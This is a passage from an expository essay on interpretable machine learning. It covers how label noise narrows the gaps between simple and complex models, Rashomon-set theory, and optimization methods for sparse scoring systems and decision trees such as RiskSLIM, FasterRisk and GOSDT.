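In a second experiment, Boner and colleagues examined all the trees whose penalized error was close to the best. These trees also had fewer leaves as the researchers added noise.

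The close match in tree size mostly confirms the algebra, because the 250 copies approximate an average over all possible flips. The stable test accuracy is more informative. However, the experiment did not include refitting a forest or a boosted model at each noise level, so it did not measure whether the advantage of complex models shrank. The original labels also contained an unknown amount of noise.

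### What the argument depends on

If one model has a lower error than another on clean labels, it also has a lower error when every label has the same chance of being flipped, provided that chance is below one half. Diochnos points out that this holds even when no model in the class is perfect. Noise therefore favors a simpler model only if the sample is finite or the analyst penalizes complexity.

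In her 2025 essay, Rudin makes a stronger claim, that highly complex neural networks have had no impact on many noisy problems "because they can't". The mathematics supports the weaker conclusion that when noise is heavy, any gain is small in percentage points and hard to obtain from a few thousand records.

If the noise differs between people, it can even change which model ranks higher. Manwani and Sastry give an example with 16 points and two straight-line classifiers, A and B. On clean labels A is better, with two errors to B's four. They share one error, so the comparison depends on one point that only A gets wrong and three that only B gets wrong. If labels flip at a rate of 12.5% on A's point and 40% on B's three, A's error adds 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75 to its expected number of errors on the noisy labels. B's errors add 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total, so B is now expected to make fewer errors.

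Noise of this kind could help either a simple model or a complex one, depending on whose predictions the complex model improves. Suppose the complex model changes its prediction to the more likely outcome for some people in a group of 1,000. It gains one percentage point of accuracy if those are 100 people with a true risk of 55%, but 1.8 points if they are 20 people with a true risk of 95%. A complex model that identifies a small group of people who are almost certain to default can therefore keep a clear advantage on a task that is very noisy overall.

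Theorem 1 does not apply directly when flip rates differ between people. Boner and colleagues suggest applying it to the lowest rate, treated as uniform noise that everyone shares, though they accept that separating the noise this way is not always realistic. This approach also raises the penalty only slightly when some people's outcomes are predictable. If the lowest flip rate is 5%, a penalty of 0.01 rises to 0.011.

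Most programs minimize a smoother loss than the error rate, such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression, because minimizing the error rate itself is computationally hard. Manwani and Sastry call a loss noise-tolerant if a model fitted to noisy labels is as accurate on clean labels as one fitted to clean labels. Squared error has this property for linear models when every label is flipped with the same probability *r*, since the flips multiply all the weights by 1 − 2*r* and leave every yes-or-no prediction unchanged. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh and Manwani, 2014) cites earlier examples in which log loss, exponential loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines are not noise-tolerant.

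This failure can affect boosting. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes AdaBoost, an early boosting method, as well known for its sensitivity to random flips. It also cites a proof by Long and Servedio that random flips can cause any booster that minimizes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss to fail. The proof became influential, and *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes a series of papers that cite it, some as a case against convex losses in general. But the proof does not establish how often boosting fails on records of parolees or borrowers. Logistic regression also minimizes a convex loss, so the problem is not limited to complex models.

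Uniform label noise shrinks differences between models more for predicted probabilities than for yes-or-no guesses. By Hand's formula for label error, uniform flips at rate *r* multiply differences in risk by 1 − 2*r*, so squared differences are multiplied by (1 − 2*r*)². Suppose the best model that predicts risk as a sum of feature effects has a Brier score 0.02 worse than the true risks. With 30% flips, the shortfall is only 0.0032. Friedman suggested that flexible models might predict probabilities better even where error rates are similar, but uniform noise would make that advantage harder to see as well.

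Boner and colleagues also proved a result for exponential loss, but it concerns noise in the features. If every feature in a linear model contains random measurement error with standard deviation *s*, the expected loss is the original loss multiplied by exp(*s*²‖*w*‖²/2), where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The error therefore pushes the weights toward zero, but it does not by itself reduce the number of features. The result does not cover noise in outcomes, such as when a borrower unexpectedly loses a job.

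The results for finite data sets are also limited because they average over every way chance could have flipped the labels, while a lender or court has only one set of outcomes. Boner and colleagues expect a single set to behave like the average in large samples, but not necessarily in small ones. With 1,000 records and a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding if it reduces training errors by more than ten, and a search through many possible splits may find such a leaf by chance. Noise could then make the fitted tree larger, unless cross-validation leads the analyst to raise the penalty.

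Even where noise favors less flexible models, those models aren't necessarily easy to interpret. Mentch and Zhou (2019, *Randomization as Regularization*) measure a model's flexibility by its degrees of freedom, defined as the sum of the covariances between each training outcome and the model's prediction for it, divided by the noise variance. For an ordinary linear regression, this equals the number of fitted coefficients. For a random forest, which is hard to interpret because it averages hundreds of trees, it depends partly on how many features each split may choose from. Mentch and Zhou compared standard forests, in which each split considers a random third of the features, with bagging, a similar method in which each split considers all of them. The restriction lowered the degrees of freedom. In simulations, standard forests had their largest advantage over bagging when the signal was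 weak relative to the noise, and bagging did better when the signal was strong.

Research on linear models raises the same problem for sparsity. Best subset selection keeps the few features that fit the data best and does not shrink their weights. The lasso shrinks all the weights and sets some to zero, while ridge regression shrinks them all but keeps every feature. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) reports that best subset selection can have high variance when the signal is weak, even with only a few features, whereas the lasso's shrinkage can make it less accurate when the signal is strong. In *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017), ridge regression appeared to predict best when the variance of the signal was half that of the noise, and best subset selection predicted best only when the signal was strong.

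## Why would many good models include a simple one?

Outcome noise shrinks the gaps between models, but this helps a court or lender only if a simple model is among the best. Rudin and Semenova argue that one usually is. Their argument starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of the same crimes. On the FICO credit data, for example, Rudin and colleagues found that boosted trees and a logistic regression were similarly accurate but relied on the external risk estimate to different degrees. Scrambling that variable raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of the logistic regression by only 2%.

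Rudin argues that if there are many different good models, some of them are likely to be interpretable. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) developed this idea into a set of theorems.

### The share of models that are good

For a class *F* and a margin *θ*, the formal definition is:

Rashomon set = {*f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error in *F* + *θ*}

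The empirical Rashomon set uses training error, while the true Rashomon set uses error in the whole population, which nobody can calculate. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that is in the set.

Suppose that a parole record has two yes-or-no features, being under 25 and having earlier arrests. There are four kinds of record, and a rule predicts "yes" or "no" for each, so the class contains 2⁴ = 16 rules. In this invented example, the last column gives the extra errors from making the worse guess:

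| Record | People | Arrested again | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Under 25 only | 25 | 11 | 3 |
| Earlier arrests only | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| Both | 25 | 20 | 15 |

The best rule predicts a new arrest for everyone with earlier arrests and makes 32 errors. With a margin of six percentage points, the Rashomon set contains every rule with at most 38 errors. Four rules qualify: predict a new arrest for people with earlier arrests, for people under 25, for people with either feature, or for people with both. The Rashomon ratio is 4/16, or 25%, and two of the four rules use only one feature.

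If the outcomes were more predictable, with 1, 3, 22 and 24 new arrests in the four groups, the same rule would be best, but any change to it would add at least 19 errors. The Rashomon set would contain only that rule, and the ratio would be 6%. The rule needs only one feature, so a simple model can be accurate even when the Rashomon set is small. Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue only that a large set is a reason to expect a simple model.

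### From a large set to a simple model

Their first result compares a complex class, such as boosted trees, with a simpler class inside it, such as single trees. It assumes that at least one of the *H* simple models is in the complex class's true Rashomon set, with margin *γ*. Let *E* be the lowest true error in the complex class and *n* the sample size. With probability at least 1 − *ε*, the lowest training error in the simple class is then between

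*E* − √[ln(2*H*/*ε*)/(2*n*)] and *E* + *γ* + √[ln(1/*ε*)/(2*n*)]

With 10,000 simple models, 2,000 people and *ε* = 5%, this range runs from *E* minus 5.7 percentage points to *E* plus *γ* plus 2.7 points. The formula doesn't include the size of the complex class, so that size doesn't itself widen the range for an analyst who searches only the simple class. But the theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which is the point in dispute.

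The second result accounts for the size of the Rashomon set by treating the simple class as a random sample of the complex one. If the Rashomon ratio is *ρ*, the chance that all *H* simple models fall outside the set is about (1 − *ρ*)^*H*. With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053% makes it at least 99% likely that one or more of them is accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr describe the random sampling as artificial, because nobody chooses a simple class that way.

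The third result instead uses the distance between models, where two models are close if their predictions are similar. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius *δ*, and every complex model has a simple model within *δ* of it, then the simple model nearest to the center of the ball is inside the ball and therefore in the Rashomon set. If several separate balls fit into the set, each contains a different simple model. Rudin gives the example of a ball around a complicated polynomial, which includes smoother curves and, if the ball is large enough, may include polynomials of lower degree.

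The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth, so that moving a distance *δ* changes it by at most *Kδ*, for some constant *K*. A simple model within *δ* of the best complex model then has a loss at most *Kδ* above the best, and belongs to the set whenever *Kδ* ≤ *θ*. This is true however many other good models there are, so the result depends mainly on the assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones.

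When outcomes are noisier, a simple rule can disagree with the best rule on more people and still be nearly as accurate. Suppose the two rules disagree on a share *d* of people. The simple rule's error rate is at most *d* higher if the labels are clean, and at most (1 − 2*r*)*d* higher if labels flip at rate *r*. It is therefore certain to be within two percentage points of the best rule's if they disagree on no more than 2% of people when labels are clean, or 5% when 30% of labels are flipped.

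### Do tied algorithms indicate a large set?

Semenova and colleagues tested whether large Rashomon sets accompany accurate simple models in practice, using 38 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection for testing algorithms. They fitted logistic regression, CART trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines to each data set. They then estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven in each round of cross-validation. They counted a tree as good if its training error was within five percentage points of the lowest among the five algorithms.

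Where the ratio was large, the five algorithms' accuracies were within about five points of one another, and training and test accuracy were similarly close. Where the ratio was small, all five algorithms were accurate on some data sets (banknotes and handwritten 4s and 9s), but their accuracies differed widely on others (Monks-2 and Eye State).

The ratios that Semenova and colleagues call large are around 10⁻³⁷%, far below the 0.0053% in their random-sampling example. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, so each arrangement of questions allows 2¹²⁸ ways to label the leaves. The researchers gave each sampled tree the labels that fitted the training data, then weighted the results to allow for the other labelings. The ratio for the credit card data, 2.9387 × 10⁻³⁷%, equals 1/2¹²⁸, which is what this method gives if every sampled tree is good. By the same calculation, about 75% of the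 sampled trees were good on the voting data and 0.03% on the banknote data.

When every randomly sampled tree is good, the five-point margin may be too wide. Suppose that 20% of borrowers default and the best model is wrong for 17%. Predicting that nobody will default is wrong for 20%, which is within the margin. Any tree with fitted labels is also within it, because it does at least as well as that prediction on the training data. A large ratio in this case shows that no model does much better than predicting that nobody will default. The margin is also wider than many of the differences that matter when people compare simple and complex models.

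The ratio also depends on how analysts write their models. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, an earlier version of the work, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) give the example of a model with separate weights for age in years and age in days. Many pairs of weights give the same predictions but count as different models. To avoid this, they count patterns, meaning distinct lists of predictions for the people in the data, instead of models. However, they prove that as the class becomes more flexible, the share of good patterns approaches a value that depends only on the margin and the number of people. For 100 people and a five-point margin, this value is about 6 × 10⁻²³, whether or not the outcomes are noisy.

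Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms and searching for a simpler model if they perform about equally well. This advice is easy to follow, and similar performance is reasonable grounds for a search, though it doesn't prove that the Rashomon set is large. If one of the similarly performing models is a logistic regression with a few features, the analyst already has a simple model and doesn't need the theorem.

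### The last step from noise to simpler models

In 2023, Semenova and colleagues proposed an explanation for why Rashomon sets should be large when outcomes are noisy, which the 2022 theorems don't explain. In their four-step path from noise to simpler models, noise leads an analyst to choose a smaller class of models, and finally, good models make up a larger share of that class. By the 2022 argument, these good models may then include an even simpler one.

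Proposition 6 states this for decision trees on yes-or-no features in which every path asks *d* questions. Besides a mild limit on the number of features, it makes two assumptions:

- In every tree in the Rashomon set, each leaf classifies at least *θn* more people correctly than incorrectly, where *n* is the number of people in the data.
- There are at least *d* "bad" features, and no tree that uses only bad features is in the set.

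Under the proposition's assumptions, the Rashomon ratio is lower at depth *d* + 1 than at depth *d*. The first assumption implies that changing the label of any leaf takes a good tree out of the Rashomon set. Each arrangement of questions therefore has at most one good labeling out of 2^(2^*d*), so the ratio is at most 1/4 at depth one, 1/16 at depth two and 1/256 at depth three. The ratio falls mainly because deeper trees have more labelings that no fitting program would produce, such as predicting success in a leaf where most people failed. The lower ratio doesn't show that the best shallow tree is nearly as accurate as the best deep one.

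Semenova and colleagues consider both assumptions typical in practice, but noise makes the first harder to satisfy. A tree with training error *e* classifies (1 − 2*e*)*n* more people correctly than incorrectly. Each leaf must contribute at least *θn* to this surplus, so the tree can have at most (1 − 2*e*)/*θ* leaves. With an error of 30% and a margin *θ* of five points, the limit is eight leaves, or a depth of three. With a one-point margin, it is 40 leaves, or a depth of five.

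The proof may also overcount good trees. It counts every tree with at least one good feature and the right labels as a member of the Rashomon set, but such a tree might split on the good feature only once, near the bottom, and still predict badly. The count is therefore an upper limit, and comparing upper limits at two depths does not establish which depth has the higher ratio.

Direct calculations avoid this problem. Semenova and colleagues studied trees of depth one to seven on 14 data sets and linear models with one to four features on six, with one data set used for both. They listed the good trees with TreeFARMS, a program that finds every sparse tree within a given margin of the best. The share of good trees fell as depth increased, and the share of good patterns fell as the linear models gained features. For trees, much of this fall would occur on almost any data, because the number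 of bad labelings grows with depth.

### Does noise enlarge the Rashomon set?

Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the analyst keeps the same model class. Flipping labels uniformly at rate *r* multiplies every gap in error by 1 − 2*r*, so a model is within *θ* of the best on noisy labels exactly when it is within *θ*/(1 − 2*r*) on clean ones. With 30% flips and a two-point margin, the true Rashomon set can include models up to five points worse than the best on clean labels. Uniform flips cannot shrink the true set (Theorem 8 of the 2022 paper), and they enlarge it only if some models lie between the old limit and the new one.

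In 2023, Semenova and colleagues tested this on 12 data sets, using trees of depth at most four. They again flipped up to 25% of the labels and listed the good trees at each rate. On average, the number of good trees and the number of distinct patterns both rose with the flip rate. Data sets that were harder to predict from the start, such as COMPAS and FICO, also had more good trees. This is good evidence that noise enlarges the set of good trees, but all the trees were fairly small, and the experiment did not test whether any of them matched a forest or a boosted model.

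More trees do not necessarily mean more variety, because many could make nearly the same predictions. The researchers therefore measured pattern diversity, the average share of people on whom two patterns from the Rashomon set disagree. If *aᵢ* is the share of patterns that classify person *i* correctly,

pattern diversity = (2/*n*) Σ *aᵢ*(1 − *aᵢ*)

In the parole example, the four good rules agree about the 50 people who have both features or neither. They split evenly on each of the other 50, so *aᵢ* is 1/2 for those people and the diversity is (2/100) × 50 × 1/4 = 0.25.

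Theorem 10 gives an upper bound on diversity that depends on the lowest training error *L*:

pattern diversity ≤ 2(*L* + *θ*)(1 − *L* − *θ*) + 2*θ*

With a two-point margin, the bound is 0.17 if the best model is wrong for 5% of people and 0.48 if it is wrong for 30%. Uniform label noise raises the bound, but diversity itself could stay well below it. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that they have no lower bound and that the evidence linking noise to these measures is mostly experimental. In the flipping experiment, diversity rose on most of the 12 data sets but stayed about the same on FICO and on data about visits to bars, which they suggest were already very noisy.

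The 2023 paper does prove that noise raises the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, but the theorem concerns random error in the features. Noise in the outcomes has a different effect. As Semenova and colleagues showed in 2019, the good ridge models fill an ellipsoid around the best weights *ŵ*:

(*w* − *ŵ*)ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X* + *CI*)(*w* − *ŵ*) ≤ *θ*

Here *X* is the table of features, *C* is the penalty on large weights and *I* is the identity matrix. The outcomes affect the ellipsoid's center, *ŵ*, but not its size. With *θ* and *C* fixed, outcome noise therefore does not change the volume of the Rashomon set.

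A simple model can still enter the set without the set growing. If the outcomes are coded −1 and 1, uniform flips shrink the fitted weights toward zero on average, including any weights on interactions. The ellipsoid moves toward the models without interactions and may eventually include one. The size of the set therefore does not reliably indicate whether it includes a simple model.

Noise in the features does not always enlarge the set of good models. The 2022 paper considers two equally common groups whose values on one feature follow bell curves with the same spread. Each model predicts a person's group using a cut-off on that feature. In numerical checks, the range of good cut-offs was narrowest when the groups' means were about two standard deviations apart, where the best cut-off is wrong for 16% of people. The range widens when the groups overlap more, because the choice of cut-off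 matters less, and also when they overlap less, because any cut-off in the gap between them works. Semenova, Rudin and Parr expect recidivism, and perhaps loan default, to resemble the heavily overlapping case, because many small random events contribute to each outcome.

### When no simple model is close

The assumption that every complex model has a simple one near it can fail, as it does for the borrowers whose risk was high only if they had exactly one of two features. In a version without noise, the four groups are equal in size, and the outcome always happens in the two groups with exactly one feature and never in the other two, so a four-leaf tree is always right.

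An additive classifier gives *a* points for the first feature and *b* for the second, and predicts the outcome when the total is above a cut-off *c*. If it is right about people with neither feature and people with only one, *c* is at least 0 and both *a* and *b* are above *c*. Then *a* + *b* is also above *c*, so the classifier is wrong about people with both, and its accuracy is at most 75%.

When 30% of the labels are flipped, the tree's accuracy is 70% and the best additive classifier's is 60%. The noise has reduced the gap from 25 percentage points to 10, but collecting more data won't reduce it further. For the gap to shrink to two points, the flip rate would have to be 46%, and the tree would be right only 54% of the time.

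Having many good models does not guarantee that one of them is simple. Suppose we add 18 irrelevant yes-or-no features, so that there are more than a million equally common kinds of record. With clean labels, any rule that differs from the correct one on at most 5% of these kinds is at least 95% accurate. There are more than 2^52,000 such rules, but none is additive, because the best additive classifier is still only 75% accurate.

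This example counts against additive models and scoring systems, but a four-leaf tree is simple too. Rudin and colleagues recommend additive models with pairwise interactions for data that need more complexity, and this example needs only one interaction. They defend the closeness assumption for trees by citing a proof that any boosted model is equivalent to a single deeper tree. That tree may be far too large to read, since combining two trees of depth three can require a depth of six and 64 leaves. They also argue that shallow trees approximate complex ones well if the complex ones are not deep enough to overfit. In their experience, a single tree of depth about five often performs as well as a boosted model on tabular data.

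Approximation theory alone does not guarantee that the good models will include a simple one. The 2019 paper lists a bound on the error from approximating a smooth function of *d* features by dividing the feature space into *N* cells and giving each a constant value. The bound is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*), so halving it takes 2^*d* times as many cells, or four times as many with two features and 1,024 times as many with ten. A small tree can do much better if the risk depends mainly on a few features, but that varies with the data.

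Rudin and colleagues accept that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. They use this to explain why a simple model usually loses accuracy when it copies a black-box model but doesn't have to when it is fitted to real outcomes. The copy has to reproduce every detail of a fixed function, even those that barely affect accuracy on noisy outcomes.

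*REALitrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) tested the exactly-one-of-two pattern with 20 features and 5% to 45% of labels flipped. It compared ways of choosing which records to label next, including choosing those on which the good sparse trees disagreed most and using disagreement within a random forest. With 25% of labels flipped, the method based on sparse trees reached its highest accuracy nearly 100 labels sooner. With 45% flipped, its advantage disappeared. Sparse trees found by exhaustive search can therefore be useful for this pattern under moderate noise, but the test compared ways of collecting data, not the final accuracy of a tree and a forest.

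*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect more broadly to information lost in learning, through the complexity of the data distribution and of the approximation. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) includes a theorem on recovering the true Rashomon set from a finite sample by widening the margin. This helps because analysts can observe only the empirical set, but it does not bring simple models any closer to complex ones.

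*Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), a study of software-engineering data, accepts that noise leads to large Rashomon ratios. But it argues that when the ratio is large, the chosen model reflects random variation in the data rather than a stable signal. A simple model from a large Rashomon set can therefore predict well without identifying the features that matter.

Even when an accurate simple model exists, the theorems don't identify it. Finding the best sparse tree or scoring system is generally NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Semenova, Rudin and Parr present their results as a reason to attempt the search.

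## How are accurate simple models built?

Analysts long relied on shortcuts that sacrificed some accuracy because finding the best small model is hard. Newer programs search directly for a model that is both small and accurate, and they can rule out most candidates without examining each one.

### What the shortcuts cost

The oldest way to simplify a model is to give each feature a single weight, even where the risk follows a curve. Suppose the risk of a new arrest is 60% at age 20, 40% at 30, 38% at 40 and 36% at 50. A logistic regression with one weight for age would predict about 55%, 47%, 40% and 33%. A model with a single yes-or-no feature, "under 25", would predict 60% for the youngest group and 38% for everyone else, which is much closer to the actual risks.

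CART builds a tree greedily, picking the question that best separates the outcomes, then doing the same within each branch, without revisiting earlier choices. This fails for the borrowers whose risk is 70% if they have exactly one of two features and 10% otherwise. Splitting on either feature alone leaves a risk of 40% on both sides, so CART would prefer any irrelevant feature with a slight chance association with the outcome. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which greedy trees were one or two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones on average, and as much as ten points less on some data sets. Better tree-building could plausibly close the small gap between Breiman's tree and his forest on the diabetes data, but probably not the much larger gap on letters of the alphabet.

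Scoring systems often lost accuracy when analysts fitted a logistic regression and then rounded its weights. Liu and colleagues give the example of a lasso model with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the last three features drop out and the first counts no more than the second and third. The lasso had also shrunk the weights before rounding.

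Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, tested risk scores on 22,530 records of released prisoners. The records had 48 features, and the outcome was arrest within three years. Each score could use at most five features, each worth between −5 and 5 points. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed risk.

| How the points were set | Features used | Calibration error | AUC |
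|---|---|---|---|
| Round each weight | 1 | 7.3% | 0.555 |
| Enlarge the weights, then round | 5 | 24.2% | 0.692 |
| One point per feature, plus or minus | 5 | 21.8% | 0.698 |
| Round 1,100 models, adjust the points, keep the best | 4 | 1.4% | 0.676 |
| Optimize the points directly (RiskSLIM) | 5 | 2.4% | 0.699 |

Burgess's method, which assigns one point per feature, ranked people almost as well as the optimized score, as Dawes's work would lead us to expect. But its predicted risks were off by 22 percentage points on average, so on these data optimization mainly improved the predicted probabilities.

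### Optimizing the points

Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, introduced SLIM, a method that chooses features and their points together. It minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each feature with nonzero points, and it restricts the points to a short list of values. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) argues that smoother losses and lasso penalties, which analysts had adopted for speed, make models less accurate and less sparse. It also argues that integer-programming software has made them unnecessary for many data sets.

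SLIM produces yes-or-no predictions, and its totals do not translate into risks. RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's later method, replaces the error rate with the loss used in logistic regression. It chooses whole-number points *λ* to minimize

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢSᵢ*)) + *C*₀‖*λ*‖₀

Here *Sᵢ* is person *i*'s total, including a constant, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. ‖*λ*‖₀ is the number of features with nonzero points, so *C*₀ is the largest increase in loss the analyst will accept to remove one feature. The analyst can add other conditions, such as allowing at most three cut-offs for age.

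Trying every possibility is impractical. There are about 170 billion ways to choose five of 48 features and give each between −5 and 5 points, even before choosing the constant.

RiskSLIM uses cutting planes to avoid most of this work. The logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so a plane that touches it at one place lies on or below it everywhere. The program approximates the loss by the highest of several such planes and finds the points that minimize the approximation plus the penalty. This minimum is therefore a lower bound on the best possible value. Using the true loss for the same points gives an upper bound. The program then adds a plane at that location and repeats until the two bounds meet. It needs the data only when it adds a plane, so for a given number of features, that part of the work grows in proportion to the number of records.

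In its basic form, this method stalls because the whole-number problem it must solve exactly gets harder each round. On 50,000 simulated records with 20 features, it stalled in the 86th round and had only a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version first allows fractional points. If the best solution gives a feature 2.4 points, the program divides the search into one region where that feature gets at most 2 points and another where it gets at least 3. It adds planes only at whole-number solutions and discards any region whose lower bound is no better than the best score found so far. On the same data, this version found a score within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and the optimal score in just under four hours.

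With further improvements, RiskSLIM was run for up to 20 minutes on each of six real data sets with 14 to 113 features. It proved its five-feature score optimal on two of them. On the other four, the remaining gap between the bounds ranged from 3.5% to 27.8%, and it was 3.9% for the released prisoners.

### From points to a probability

Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for seizures in intensive care. The data were 5,427 recordings of patients' brain activity, with 87 features, and the outcome was a seizure in the next 24 hours. The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, has six items:

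| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three listed periodic or rhythmic patterns | 1 |
| A pattern overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A patient with earlier seizures, epileptiform discharges and brief rhythmic discharges has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. The constant is −3, so *S* = 4 − 3 = 1 and the risk of a seizure is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The risks for totals of 0 to 5 points are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7, so the odds rise from even at three points to 2.7 to 1 at four.

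The doctors also wanted to know how well a score could perform if it used at most four features and met several other conditions. RiskSLIM found such a score and proved that no other permitted score had a lower training loss. Its AUC was 0.801, compared with about 0.75 for the best score from rounding methods and 0.844 for a penalized logistic regression with 29 features and fractional weights. Because of the proof, Ustun and Rudin could attribute the gap between 0.801 and 0.844 to the doctors' conditions rather than to a poor fit.

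### Scaling before rounding

RiskSLIM slows down when many features overlap. Liu and colleagues ran it with a 15-minute limit, and it timed out on the COMPAS data for scores with more than two features and on the FICO data for scores with more than one. Their own program, FasterRisk, finishes within minutes but does not prove that its scores are optimal.

FasterRisk first uses beam search to look for a good sparse model with fractional weights. It keeps the ten best one-feature models, tries adding each remaining feature to each of them, keeps the ten best two-feature models, and continues until the models reach the chosen size. This assumes that a good five-feature model contains a good four-feature model, so the search can miss features that are useful only in combination. The program then swaps features one at a time to collect other models with similar losses, which gives users a choice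 of scores.

FasterRisk then multiplies the weights by up to 20 different numbers before rounding. For example, multiplying the earlier lasso weights by 3.45 makes the largest weight 5. Rounding then gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which keeps all six features and roughly preserves the proportions between their weights. FasterRisk rounds the weights one at a time, choosing each step to limit the increase in loss.

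FasterRisk divides the total by the same multiplier before converting it into a risk, so the formula becomes 1/(1 + e^(−*S*/3.45)). The method in the table that enlarged the weights before rounding omitted this division, so its predicted risks were too extreme. Dividing also allows each point to change the risk by a smaller amount. In one FasterRisk score for breast lesions, an extra point multiplies the odds of cancer by only about 1.4, and successive points raise the risk from 35% to 42% to 50%. The wider choice of scores helped FasterRisk achieve higher AUCs than RiskSLIM.

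### Building curves from steps

An analyst can build a step function by replacing a numeric feature, such as age, with yes-or-no features for different cut-offs. If "under 25" adds 0.8 to the total and "under 35" adds 0.3, a 22-year-old gets 1.1, a 30-year-old gets 0.3 and a 40-year-old gets 0. *Sparse Additive Model Pruning for Order-Based Causal Structure Learning* (2026) includes a proof that step functions with enough steps can come as close as we like to any continuous curve.

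Sparse methods penalize each cut-off the model uses. Rudin and colleagues used one such method, FastSparse, to fit an additive model with 11 features to the FICO data in 3.15 seconds.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds a curve for each feature from many small corrections. The program sorts each feature's values into bins and starts with flat curves. It then takes the features in turn, fits a small tree to the current errors using only that feature, and adds the tree's output to the feature's curve. It repeats this cycle many times. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies EBMs to genetic sequences, notes that the method assumes nothing about a curve's shape.

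With its pair terms, the EBM's total becomes

*S* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each pair term is a function of two features, such as age and blood pressure. With 23 features there are 253 possible pairs, so the standard software uses a greedy procedure called FAST to select the pairs that most reduce the remaining errors.

### Searching for the best tree

GOSDT, the program that Boner and colleagues used, comes from *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020). To minimize the error rate plus the penalty *λ* per leaf, it treats every group of people who could reach a question as a separate problem. The lowest cost for a group is the smaller of two quantities:

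- the cost of stopping, which is *λ* plus the errors from giving everyone in the group the same prediction, as a share of all records
- the cost of asking the best available question, which is the sum of the lowest costs for the two groups it creates

The program can often rule out splitting a group without trying any questions. Suppose that there are 1,000 records, *λ* is 0.01, and eight people in a group of 200 were arrested again. Predicting "no" for the whole group adds a penalty of 0.01 for the leaf and 8/1,000 for the errors, or 0.018 in total. Any question would create at least two leaves, which would add at least 0.02 even if they made no errors, so the best choice is to leave the group whole.

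Bounds also let the program rule out many trees at once. Suppose it has found a tree with a score of 0.31, where lower is better. If the lower bounds for the groups under and over 25 add up to 0.32, no tree that starts by splitting people at 25 can be best. This technique is called branch and bound. GOSDT also stores each group's result for reuse, because asking about age and then arrests produces the same four groups as asking in the opposite order. The search ends when the upper and lower bounds for the whole data set meet. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022), which adapts GOSDT to numerical outcomes, identifies tight bounds as the key to eliminating large parts of the search.

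The number of possible trees still grows very quickly with depth. With 100 yes-or-no features, the questions in a full tree can be arranged in about 90 trillion ways at depth three and about 7 × 10²⁹ ways at depth four. Babbar and colleagues say exact methods are practical only up to medium-sized data sets with tens of features, and only for shallow trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that exact methods can rarely go deeper than four levels, and that most need numeric features converted to yes-or-no form, which usually loses information. A method that handles numeric features directly struggles beyond depth three, according to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026).

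Fitting a complex model first can shorten the search. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses boosted trees, such as 40 trees with one question each, to guide GOSDT. The algorithm considers only the cut-offs in those trees and uses their errors to estimate how low a group's loss could be. The resulting tree may not be the best possible one for the original data, but there are guarantees relative to the boosted model. GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find Rudin and colleagues' seven-leaf tree for the FICO data.

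Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do most harm near the top of a tree and little near the leaves. Their SPLIT algorithm therefore searches the first few levels thoroughly, assuming greedy choices below them, and then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. It was more than 100 times faster than exact methods, with a negligible loss of performance. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, tests each possible first question by completing both branches greedily, keeps the question with the best total score, and repeats the process in each branch. This solves the example of the two-feature borrowers, because a greedy second question separates the high-risk groups once the first has divided them. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) speeds up LicketySPLIT and uses it to find whole sets of good trees.

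### How simple are the results?

A five-item score or a seven-leaf tree fits on an index card, but an explainable boosting machine (EBM) generally does not. In one recent experiment, researchers allowed EBMs 256 bins per feature. With 23 features, that permits up to 5,865 steps, not counting pair terms. The model would still be additive, so a reader could look up any one contribution, but checking every step against expert knowledge would take a long time.

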